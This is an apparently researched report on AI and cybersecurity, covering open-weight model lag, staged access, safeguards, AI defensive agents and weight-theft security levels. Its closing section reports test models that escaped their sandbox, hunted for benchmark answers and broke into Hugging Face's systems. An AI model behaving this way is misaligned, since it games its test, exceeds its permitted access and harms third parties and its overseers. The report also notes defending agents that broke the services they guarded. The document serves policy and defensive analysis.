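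*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days between the release of the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher general score and the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by 3 December.

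Lags measured on release day are therefore the shortest ones. Suppose a closed model had a skill slightly beyond K3's. Unless another open model had it first, attackers had to wait for K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out about 100 days after K3's, so the delay could have been as long as 195 days. Cautious defenders should still plan on the shorter figure, because they can't know which skills the next open model will have.

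### A Mythos-level model that anyone can download

Adding AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months to the date of a closed model gives a forecast of when an open-weight equivalent will appear:

| Closed model | Date | Forecast for an open-weight equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | August to November 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | October 2026 to January 2027 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | January to April 2027 |
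| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | March to June 2027 |

In its spring report, *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the think tank IAPS similarly expected China to have a Mythos-level model by November 2026. AISI was more cautious, warning that its results didn't predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot scheduled for release in late July, completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, slightly further than Claude Opus 4.6 but well short of the early version of Mythos Preview.

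K3.1 Pro came out on 23 October, and its weights followed on 4 November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger security than the earlier ones. AISI treats Mythos 5 as the closed frontier of June, so K3.1 Pro has presumably also caught up with Mythos Preview. K3.1 Pro's weights became public 211 days after Mythos Preview's launch, just inside the forecast window, and about five months after Mythos 5's.

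*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small company network called Doing Life in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither model took over Zero Energy, which both Astra models had beaten. Each successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

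Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so either model could be much better than the other. The cyber ranges also had no human defenders. The comparison covers attacks on networks, whereas Kimi K3 was weakest at building exploits. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real flaws, K3.1 Pro improved greatly but remained behind the best closed models. It is therefore safer to call K3.1 Pro Mythos-level at attacking networks than at writing exploits for browsers and operating systems.

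According to Martin, the NCSC thinks open-weight models are likely to match today's best closed models in 2027, which is consistent with the last two rows of the table.

### Staged access

Giving a new model to selected defenders first lets them start work before attackers get access, though it does little to slow rival developers. Carlini and colleagues gave this head start as the purpose of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for Mythos Preview. OpenAI's Daybreak is similar.

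Glasswing's first partners had about seven months before K3.1 Pro's weights came out. An organisation that needed twenty months for repairs would still be exposed for thirteen months after that. Outsiders had only about five months, because Anthropic did not put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on public sale until 9 June.

Much of that time went unused. On 2 November, two days before K3.1 Pro's weights became public, open-source maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic's partners, who have paid staff, probably patched a larger share of the flaws in their own software.

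Staged access also favours those who are already well protected. The launch partners were mainly large technology companies, according to IAPS, and more than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic gave only $4 million to open-source security groups, compared with its $100 million in credits. The programme seemed to leave out big makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric, whose products run power grids and water plants. Mythos Preview also cost about five times as much to run as Opus 4.6, so a volunteer maintainer who was given access would still have needed money to use it.

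Small users don't necessarily need access themselves. The town council is safer if the maker of Ferry, its file-transfer program, can search the code for flaws and send out a patch. But a company as small as Ferry's maker is likely to be left off a list of important partners. Anthropic's later credits and scanning service for open-source projects help with this, although they don't cover commercial software like Ferry.

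Some critics doubt that restricting a model achieves anything, because older models already find many flaws. IAPS points out that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 in open-source software before Mythos Preview appeared. Weaker models in purpose-built systems have also sometimes outperformed stronger ones. The usual reply is that finding a flaw is not the same as exploiting it, and Opus 4.6 almost never managed to exploit one on its own.

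That reply is convincing for attacks that need new exploits. But staged access would have done little to prevent the AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC described in November, because none of them relied on a new weakness.

### Safeguards on models for sale

Rival companies soon sold models as good as the restricted one. UK AISI and CAISI reported that by August, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, and the best did so in six or seven of ten attempts. But the testers had turned off the models' outer layer of safeguards. Those safeguards were on for ordinary customers, so the release of equally capable rival models didn't by itself give attackers unrestricted use of the skill.

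A provider can train a model to refuse harmful requests, block them with a separate filter, or pass them to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with some requests to Fable 5. Refusals have become more common. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra refused far more requests than GPT-5.6 Sol. The ARTEX attackers' preference for DeepSeek may suggest that safeguards push criminals towards other models, but DeepSeek's low prices could explain it equally well.

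Open-weight models are much easier to misuse. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the British and American tests, and K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks. Even if it had refused, anyone with the weights could modify the model. Perfect safeguards on every closed model would therefore hold attackers back only until an open model could do the same job.

Safeguards also hinder defenders, because a company testing its own network asks an AI model for much the same things as an intruder would. According to Martin, Anthropic said on 8 December that it would block all customers from using Claude for work on breaking encryption. That makes Claude less useful to criminals, and also to researchers who want to show that old encryption keys are no longer safe.

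### Removing attack material from training

Removing material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training lowered its score on Moonshot's exploit test from 90.5% to 81%. K3 had scored 33.3% about three months earlier.

By a rough calculation, the removal set the model back by two to four weeks. Without it, the score would have risen 57.2 points in the 99 days between the two releases. At a steady pace, the 9.5 points lost equal 16 days of progress. The last points before 100% are usually the hardest to gain, and allowing for that by measuring progress in the odds of success gives about 27 days.

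Removing the attack material set attackers back even less, because they can choose another model. Constantin reports that DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, higher than K3.1 Pro scored afterwards. K3.1 Pro would have scored 90.5% without the removal, so the best score available to attackers fell by less than five points. Removing attack material would do more if the other leading open-weight developers did it too.

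It might also work better if a developer left the material out from the start. K3.1 Pro is a poor test of this, because Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more of the later stage of training.

### Limits on distillation

Developers can catch up faster through distillation, which means training their own model on a stronger model's outputs. On 8 September the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and CISA warned of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models by China-based companies. If American companies could prevent it, their rivals would have to develop more of the same capabilities themselves.

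It isn't clear how much this would slow the spread of hacking skill. If distillation explains K3's weakness at exploits, as The Decoder suggested, the reason may be that a model that refuses hacking requests produces few examples of hacking to copy. Safeguards would then delay rival developers as well as attackers. But K3.1 Pro improved very quickly, which Moonshot AI credits to large-scale reinforcement learning. This trial-and-error training suits hacking well and doesn't have to rely on another company's model.

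Chip restrictions are another way to slow rivals. IAPS recommends keeping them because computing power helps both to train models and to run them for longer on difficult attacks. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. Even if the accusation is true, the ban may still have made the chips more expensive or harder to get.

Open models may be gaining on closed ones. Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If open models started 4.4 months behind and both rates continued, they would catch up in about eleven months. This projection is probably too simple, because developers who rely partly on distillation will find it harder to improve as they run out of stronger models to copy.

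### Countries without a frontier developer

Governments can also restrict access by nationality. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. The disruption to the public didn't last, since a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1, was publicly available by September.

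Foreign defenders who lose access could lose their whole head start. If a country's defenders can't use a new capability until an open-weight model has it, they get it on the same day as attackers. H then equals L, and the period of exposure is D, the full time needed for repairs. An organisation that needs six months for repairs is exposed for all six, while an American one that started seven months earlier has already finished.

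In practice the difference is smaller, because patches reach countries where the models aren't available. When Microsoft or Mozilla fixes a flaw, a hospital in Portugal gets the update too. The disadvantage falls mainly on software that only local companies or governments maintain. Woodward and Rogoyski also consider the danger to be in the future, since most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings that an organisation can fix without a frontier model.

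Few countries could build their own replacement if they lost access to a frontier model. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, and the cost of a leading model rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that countries negotiate guarantees of access, share resources within their regions and keep open-weight models as a hedge, since nobody can withdraw a model that a country has already downloaded.

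In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems during a test. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports his argument and quotes a critic, Papadatos, who replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. That objection is stronger for hospitals than for Hugging Face, whose engineers can start using a new model during an attack.

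The US government has so far not restricted open-weight models. Mozilla reports that the government considered banning them in the summer and decided against it. Its voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of closed frontier models reportedly doesn't cover open ones. A ban would have had little effect on criminals abroad, because the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies and copies are already in circulation.

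## What defenders can automate and who falls behind

Patches remove flaws, but defenders also have to deal with intruders who still get in. AI agents guarding test networks have made AI attackers much less successful. In other tests, defending agents broke the services they were protecting, which is a good reason to have people approve drastic actions. An organisation with nobody on duty at night would gain the most from an agent that acts without approval, but would also be the least able to catch its mistakes.

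### Detection, response, containment and recovery

Suppose an intruder gets into the hospital group that tests each patch for two weeks. Its staff have to notice the intruder (detection), work out what has happened and what to do about it (response), stop the intrusion from spreading (containment) and get everything running again (recovery).

AI is best suited to detection, because a network produces far more records than people can read. Lohn notes that defenders discard much of this data to keep the rest manageable. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with the NCSC, lists better threat detection as one of three ways AI could help defenders.

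False alarms are the main obstacle to letting a detector act alone. Suppose the hospital group logs a million events a day, ten of them caused by an intruder. A detector that catches 90% of the intruder's events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest raises nine real alarms and about 1,000 false ones. If a language model then checks every alarm, keeping 90% of the real ones and dismissing 99% of the false ones, about eight real alarms and ten false ones remain. One analyst can check those, but an agent that disconnected a machine at every alarm would needlessly disrupt the hospital ten times a day.

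GreyNoise's *AI Cyber Index*, launched in November 2026, tests 46 models on 145 defensive problems. A model writes a rule for spotting an attack, or lists the evidence of one, and GreyNoise checks the answer against recorded data it has already labelled. Detection, at least of known attacks, can therefore be graded automatically, much as hacking can.

Responding to a break-in takes more judgement. *SecRespond* (2026) gives an agent a disk copy from a real cloud machine after a staged break-in, along with a security product's alerts. The agent investigates and writes a report, which another language model grades against a checklist. Real investigators also have to allow for evidence the intruder has planted or altered, and *OpenSec* (2026) measures how well calibrated agents are under those conditions. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of such tests, warns that results depend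 on the operating conditions, so scores from different tests can't be ranked against each other.

The most encouraging results concern containment. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers succeeded 41–100% of the time on undefended test networks and 0–55% when AI agents defended them. On a simulated military network, a defender running Claude Opus 4.6 kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. It did less well on a company network, where it cut the number of compromised machines by 45% and tripled the time the attacker needed.

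Tripling the time can matter a lot if people are also watching, since each extra hour gives them another chance to catch the intruder. But no real patients or staff would have suffered if the agent had shut down the wrong machine. The agents also depended heavily on good monitoring, and they made security mistakes that human defenders make too. *COHORT* (2026) describes most other defensive agents as working in abstract simulators or following set procedures.

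There is less evidence about recovery. *SecRespond* ends with a report, so it doesn't test whether an agent could rebuild the machine. AI could help plan the order in which to restart a hospital's systems, but it can't restore data that nobody backed up. Lohn warns that AI could make recovery harder if organisations remove manual controls or their staff forget how to use them.

### Who answers for a wrong decision

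Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* opens with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are always technical and defenders' problems are always political.

As Martin summarises Chismon's case, an attacker can easily tell whether an exploit worked, while a defender often has no clear sign of success. A failed attack may have no further consequences, but a defender acts on live systems that the organisation depends on, and a faulty patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. Chismon wrote that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence that took down the same systems.

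This argument is stronger for some actions than for others. Suppose an alarm has a probability p of being real. Acting at once prevents a loss L if the alarm is real and costs C if it is false. An agent should then act alone when:

p > C / (C + L)

| Action (invented figures) | Cost if the alarm is false (C) | Loss prevented if it is real (L) | Chance of a real intrusion needed |
|---|---|---|---|
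| Disconnect one office laptop | $200 | $20,000 | 1% |
| Shut down the hospital's records system | $2 million | $1 million | 67% |

About 45% of the 18 alarms left in the earlier example were real. That is ample reason to disconnect a laptop but not to shut down the records system.

L is only the loss avoided by acting now instead of waiting for a person. If an analyst can decide within ten minutes, L is usually small. For the town council whose technician is away from Friday evening until Monday, L could be almost the entire loss from the attack. The council should therefore let an agent do more on its own than a bank should, even though the bank could supervise the agent better.

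Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat reports, and judging further automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Defenders can make some actions more reversible by delaying suspicious activity instead of stopping it. For example, if an agent holds a large file transfer until morning, a false alarm delays the transfer by a few hours. CSET, the Georgetown research centre that published a summary of Lohn's study, thinks such delays could help defenders gain more from AI than attackers do.

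Organisations can also authorise some actions in advance, so rules are part of the problem. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) points out that current rules assume people remain central to decisions, which would not hold if AI defended a power grid at machine speed. Guidance from the UK and its Five Eyes intelligence allies warns that mistakes are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review their actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

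The NCSC is nevertheless building such defences. Its *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes a national programme for AI agents that detect, analyse and respond to attacks. The trade publication Computer Weekly reports that "red" agents would look for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend against them, possibly without human intervention. Chismon says that making such actions safe is still an unsolved problem and that organisations shouldn't wait for a solution.

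### A contest between AI attackers and defenders

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested whether AI is better at attacking or defending. They ran 23 matches between pairs of AI teams, all using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In each 15-minute match, both teams had identical vulnerable machines, and each team protected its own while attacking the other's. The defenders' results depended on what counted as success:

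| Result | Teams, out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into the other team's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Patched a flaw and kept services fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Did both and kept the attacker out | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders were well ahead when patching a flaw was enough. When they also had to keep services running, neither side had a statistically significant lead. The defending agents often changed settings that had nothing to do with the flaw and lost points when a service stopped. In ten of the eleven matches that had a winner, both teams had the same attacking score, so the team that kept its own services running better won.

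The study supports Chismon's concern about live systems, but it is weak evidence that the two sides are equal. The 95% interval for the gap between break-ins and patching without disruption runs from 14 percentage points in the defenders' favour to 22 in the attackers'. The tasks weren't equivalent either, because defenders could log in to their machine with full control, while attackers started with only an address. The fifteen-minute limit was too short for many longer attacks, and people sometimes had to redirect the agents. The first author works at Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents.

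Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, so newer models might well change both sides' scores. A repeat with current models would be more useful if it lasted for days and kept the penalty for breaking services.

### Detection and deception

In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, Maschmeyer (2026) restates the case for defence that he made in *International Security*. Attackers rely on deception and defenders on detection, and he argues that language models are good at detection but struggle to be original or cunning. He concludes that AI lets attackers do more with less but does not make them much better at getting into a chosen target unnoticed. He expects the defenders' advantage to grow with the stakes, because large organisations have more data for AI to analyse.

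Maschmeyer finds support in three cases:

- In June 2025 an AI system called Xbow topped the rankings on HackerOne, a site where researchers report flaws. Many of its nearly 1,000 reports concerned fairly basic flaws.
- The espionage group that used Claude in 2025 failed against most of its targets and relied almost entirely on well-known tools.
- A small group used Claude and ChatGPT to steal 150 gigabytes from the Mexican government, but needed more than 1,000 prompts. A month earlier, hackers working without AI had taken over 15 times as much.

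All three cases are older than Claude Mythos Preview. Since then, models have written difficult exploits and, on the Zero Energy range, built their own tools, so Maschmeyer's doubts about their originality now look outdated. His claim about deception has held up better, but mainly because Zero Energy had nobody for the models to deceive. The results with AI defenders in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* fit his theory, but its strongest attacker was Opus 4.6.

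Maschmeyer's forecast depends on both sides continuing to adopt AI, defenders patching faster, and AI continuing to rely on large language models, whose weaknesses he considers intrinsic. Organisations still typically take weeks to patch, which is too slow to meet his condition, and he accepts that attackers may win if this doesn't change. His disagreement with Chismon is therefore smaller than it looks. Maschmeyer is mainly describing what the models are good at, while Chismon focuses on what organisations can safely let them do.

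### The cost of defending everything

Even a reliable defensive agent might cost too much to use everywhere. CNAS argues that the most powerful AI increasingly needs a lot of computing power to run, so defenders may be unable to afford it across all their systems. An attacker needs to pay for it only where an attack looks promising.

Suppose an organisation has 500 systems and wants a frontier model to test each one every month. If each test cost $168, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on Zero Energy, the bill would be about $1 million a year. An attacker could try five of the systems for $840. If prices fell for both sides, the defender would still pay 1,200 times as much as the attacker, but it might be able to afford the tests.

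This comparison exaggerates the difficulty for defenders when many of them use the same software. If Ferry's maker pays for one thorough search, all its customers benefit. Defenders can also use cheap models for routine monitoring and save the expensive ones for suspicious cases. The cost argument is strongest for systems that are unique to one organisation, such as a hospital's own network of equipment.

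CNAS gives two further reasons for concern. First, unreliable AI hurts defenders more than attackers, for much the same reasons that Chismon gives. Second, sophisticated attacks have so far taken months to plan, which makes them hard to coordinate with a war, and full automation could remove that limit.

### Which of the old advantages AI changes

Lohn collected nine arguments that defenders have the advantage and nine that attackers do, and considered how AI might affect each. Lohn doesn't add them up to decide which side has the advantage overall, so the last column is only a rough reading of Lohn's discussion of each argument.

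| Argument | How AI may change it | Likely to gain |
|---|---|---|
| **For defence** | | |
| Defenders design their own networks | Expert AI could help small organisations set theirs up well | Defenders |
| Defenders can limit damage in advance | AI can identify risks, but replacing people can make recovery harder | Either |
| Defenders can observe their networks | AI can read more data, though attackers may fool it | Defenders |
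| Defenders can provide computing power on site | Attackers' AI has to stay small or risk discovery | Defenders |
| Attackers must get past every defence | The result depends on which side speeds up more | Either |
| Defenders outnumber attackers | AI adds to both sides, but defenders share discoveries more freely | Defenders |
| Attacks take time | Faster attacks give less warning | Attackers |
| Attacks risk retaliation | Reliable AI may embolden states, but it may misjudge reactions | Either |
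| Attackers lack legitimacy | AI has little direct effect | Neither |
| **For attack** | | |
| One success is enough | AI allows more attempts | Attackers |
| Attackers choose the victim | AI improves targeting but may leave fewer easy targets | Either |
| Attackers choose the moment | Attackers are already quick, so defenders have more room to improve | Defenders |
| Attackers choose the goal | AI can supply knowledge of specialised systems that defenders already have | Attackers |
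| Targets are easy to find | More attacks give defenders more chances to trace the attacker | Defenders |
| Defenders must keep services running | AI could test updates and speed up patching | Defenders |
| Defenders have more bureaucracy | Slow approvals matter more as everything else speeds up | Attackers |
| Many systems share the same weakness | AI that writes more of the code may repeat its mistakes | Attackers |
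| One failure can spread | AI may concentrate information and control in a few systems | Attackers |

Defenders gain in slightly more rows of the table than attackers do, but attackers gain sooner. Most of the attackers' gains come from speed and extra attempts, which today's agents already provide. Many of the defenders' gains require AI that an organisation can trust to act alone, or expert AI that small organisations can afford and use. This fits the National Academies' view that AI will help attackers first and perhaps defenders later.

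### The adversarial discount

A defence may also lose some of its value once attackers adapt to it. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, gives the chance of a breach as:

q = q₀h / (q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds))

Here q₀ is the chance of a breach before either side uses AI, and h is how much AI strengthens the attack, starting at 1. The defender's investment in AI is d, s is the breadth of signals that AI can use, and δ is how effective the investment is. Attackers' AI raises h and lowers δ, and the drop in δ is called the adversarial discount.

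For example, suppose q₀ is 20%:

| Situation | h | δds | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side uses AI | 1 | 0 | 20% |
| Only the defender uses AI | 1 | 4 | 5% |
| Attackers' AI doubles the strength of the attack | 2 | 4 | 9% |
| It also halves the defence's effectiveness | 2 | 2 | 14% |
| Only attackers use AI | 2 | 0 | 33% |

The discount makes defensive AI less valuable in this example, but going without it would still raise the risk from 14% to 33%.

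The model depends on the assumption that attackers' AI makes whatever defenders deploy less effective over time. Bono doesn't measure this, but argues that attackers will work on evading a good detector or flood a good alarm-sorting system with alarms. That is plausible for any defence that has to recognise an attack, but much less plausible for a server disconnected from the internet or a backup stored offline, because evading detection doesn't reconnect them.

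Bono's main result concerns organisations with many "attack surfaces", such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. R compares how much an extra unit of AI helps attackers with how much it helps defenders, so defenders have the advantage when R is below 1. If a defender has a fixed capacity for examining signals and divides it equally among N surfaces, then before either side invests:

R = R₁N / (1 + γ(N − 1))

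R₁ is the ratio for a single surface. γ ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much a warning on one surface helps the defender detect attacks on the others. An odd email and an unusual login might each look harmless until one analyst or agent sees both. With R₁ at 0.5 and 20 surfaces, R is 10 if the defender connects no warnings (γ = 0), 0.95 if γ is 0.5, and 0.5 if γ is 1.

It is reasonable to assume fixed capacity when human analysts do the examining, but AI could let capacity grow. If it grew in step with the number of surfaces, R would stay at 0.5 even with no connection between the surfaces. The formula therefore describes the risk to overworked security teams better than the risk to well-funded automated ones.

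Warnings from other organisations help too, but Bono expects organisations to share too little, because the one that shares does the work while everyone benefits. He also expects them to spend too much on private defences that merely send attackers elsewhere. He bases these conclusions on economic arguments that extend the model, and doesn't prove them within it.

### Organisations that cannot absorb AI defences

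If banks improve their defences, some attackers will turn to schools, clinics and small firms. Maschmeyer expects defence to gain overall but thinks smaller organisations will suffer most from AI-assisted attacks. Over half of the organisations breached in the PaperCut campaign were schools or other educational bodies.

Keeping one person on watch at all hours takes about five full-time staff, since a week has 168 hours and a working week about 35. The council has one part-time technician. An AI agent could cover the other hours. Lohn suggests that if expert AI became widely available, small organisations might become harder targets than large ones, because they have fewer systems to attack.

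But someone has to install the agent, connect it to the right systems and decide what it may shut down. In a hospital, that decision requires knowing which equipment a ward can do without. The Five Eyes guidance warns against giving agents too much access, and someone installing one in a hurry could easily do that.

A shared service is more realistic for most small organisations. A company watching 200 councils can afford staff at night, and it can use what it learns from an attack on one council to protect the others. This would provide some of the sharing that Bono thinks is missing. But an intruder who took over the service might reach all 200 councils.

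On 1 December 2026 the NCSC called for a response to the Zero Energy results. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* says that progress in frontier AI changes the risks for all organisations. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* sets out the agency's priorities:

1. Remove internet access from systems that don't need it. Patch the rest "within hours (rather than days)", and monitor them continuously.
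2. Replace or remove internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor. Until then, assume that an intruder may already have got in.
3. Use passkeys, or multi-factor authentication where passkeys aren't possible. Keep tested backups, practise responding to incidents and remove unsupported software.

The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks. It was most concerned about those that don't meet Cyber Essentials, a government-backed set of basic protections, or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. It added that such attacks would probably be detectable, but detection helps only if someone responds in time.

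The first priority suits small organisations well. Removing a forgotten system from the internet needs no AI and little supervision, and attackers can't use AI to weaken the protection. The council can't simply take Ferry offline, though, because it uses Ferry to exchange files with outsiders. It could move to the version on the maker's servers, which gets patches the same evening.

Patching within hours is harder. The hospital group tests patches for two weeks because a faulty one could stop its systems, the danger Chismon described. Patching that fast makes more sense for a few systems that anyone on the internet can reach than for machines inside a ward.

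It is too early to know how many organisations have followed the December advice, but the NCSC says none of it is new, so earlier behaviour is a reasonable guide. According to Verizon, organisations took a median of 43 days to fix known-exploited flaws in 2025. Fixing them in eight hours would be about 130 times as fast, although Verizon's figure isn't limited to internet-facing systems. Martin reported that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, told the public in November that weaknesses had been "tolerated for far too long".

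The AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC described in November are evidence that the victims had poor basic security, but they don't show how common poor security is elsewhere. Repeated internet scans could show whether organisations are following the first two priorities by counting exposed systems that remain unpatched or unsupported, but they couldn't show whether a school has working backups or anyone to call at night.

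## AI developers as targets and AI models as intruders

An AI developer has far more security staff than a town council, but a thief would gain far more by breaking into one. Someone who copies a frontier model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, gets all the model's hacking skill at once and can remove its safeguards. No theft of a frontier model's weights is publicly known. But in 2026, models from several developers broke into other organisations' systems during tests, and OpenAI took more than a week to notice the worst case.

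### What a thief would gain

Theft of a model's weights lengthens the period of exposure, H + D − L, by shortening L, the attackers' delay. Suppose a developer finishes a model three months before giving it to selected defenders (H), who then need six months to repair their systems (D). If attackers have to wait ten months for an open-weight equivalent (L), the defenders finish a month before the attackers get it. If a thief copies the weights after one month, the defenders are exposed for eight months.

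Stealing a model that is already on sale brings limited gain, because an open-weight equivalent usually follows within months. An unreleased model is worth more. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company concluded on 7 August that its Astra model might have reached the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public with safeguards on 3 September, so a thief who stole the model in August could have had it without those safeguards nearly four weeks earlier.

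### RAND's five security levels

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed a way of grading protection against such theft in a 2024 report for RAND, an American research institute. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the company of one co-author, says the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a developer for its weights. Each of the five security levels (SL) is defined by the attacker it should stop. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, gives these budgets and times:

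| Level | Attacker it should stop | Budget | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Hobbyists and untargeted attacks | Up to $1,000 | Days |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | Weeks |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disgruntled insiders, in teams of about 10 | Up to $1 million | Months |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies, with about 100 people | Up to $10 million | A year |
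| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states, with about 1,000 people | Up to $1 billion | Years |

AI makes an attacker's money and staff a less reliable guide to what it can do. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on the Zero Energy range cost $168, well within a hobbyist's budget. Hobbyists can't match a crime syndicate yet, because the range had no defenders and the released model has safeguards. But a developer that keeps the same protections could fall to a lower security level as its attackers get better tools.

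AI developers' security levels are not public, according to *Security*, a talk by the research group FAR.AI on data centres and model weights. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described strict access controls, tests by hired attackers and rewards for people who report flaws. These measures are sensible, but the description doesn't show whether they would stop a crime syndicate, let alone a state.

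Outsiders therefore have to judge from clues such as how many people can reach the weights. Dean estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 2 at the end of 2024. This was because he assumed that about 1,000 employees worked with the weights and that a disgruntled or bribed one could be hard to stop. He thought Google might be at level 3. The FAR.AI speaker said weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own computers, though companies were increasingly keeping them inside data centres.

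Nobody has an established method for reaching level 5. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared only in 2026, and its goal is security that "could plausibly thwart" the most capable states. Dean's definition of the level is stricter and requires a 95% chance of stopping an attempt to steal the weights within two months.

The size of the weights helps defenders. Dean assumes about two terabytes, which a thief could copy in two months at less than half a megabyte a second. If the developer limited unexplained outgoing traffic to a tenth of that rate, the theft would take twenty months, by which time an equally good open-weight model would probably be available.

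That protection doesn't work for the ideas behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. These ideas could help a rival build a model sooner, though they wouldn't give a thief a working one.

### The AI 2027 security forecast

Dean wrote his estimates in April 2025 for AI 2027, a scenario of a race between the United States and China to build superhuman AI. Its central security prediction was that China would steal the weights of the best American model in early 2027. Security professionals polled at workshops broadly agreed that some state would steal a frontier American model before 2030.

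| Forecast of April 2025 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Leading American companies reach level 3 for weights in 2026 | Unknown, because companies don't publish their levels |
| China stays about six months behind until the theft | Roughly right for hacking, where AISI measured a lag of four to seven months |
| China starts merging its AI companies into one national project in mid-2026 | No sign of it: Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek still release rival models |
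| China steals the best American model in early 2027 | Not yet due |
| Going from level 3 to level 5 takes about 12 months, with top-priority government help | Untested |

The forecast underestimated what China could do without stealing weights. Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier through their own training and, according to American agencies, distillation. A state that mainly wants hacking skill therefore has less reason to risk a theft than the forecast implies. It would still have a strong reason to steal an unreleased model that could speed up AI research.

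Dean's assumptions about spies show why level 5 is so hard to reach. He assumed that 0.5% of employees with access would initially leak secrets to the other side, roughly the rate among important staff on the Manhattan Project, and that the rate would peak at 1%. At 1%, a company that cut access from 1,000 people to 200 would still have an 87% chance of having at least one spy among them. With 100 people, the chance would be 63%.

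He also expected companies to restrict their data centres' outgoing internet connections in 2026 to protect their model weights from theft. OpenAI did cut its frontier training off from the internet that year, but mainly because its own models had been getting out.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype it never meant to release, on ExploitGym, the benchmark of known software flaws. Both ran with reduced safeguards in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. They got out of that environment on 8 July, inferred that the AI platform Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into parts of its systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* notes that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

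Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. The company found no tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. Staff rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside specialists and reported the attack to the police. OpenAI (2026) later said that its models had also used four accounts on other services.

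Hugging Face's own AI monitoring helped catch the intrusion. When staff then tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked them because the records were full of real attack commands. Staff used GLM-5.2 instead and finished in hours what they said would usually take days. OpenAI's models, by contrast, were running with most of their safeguards off.

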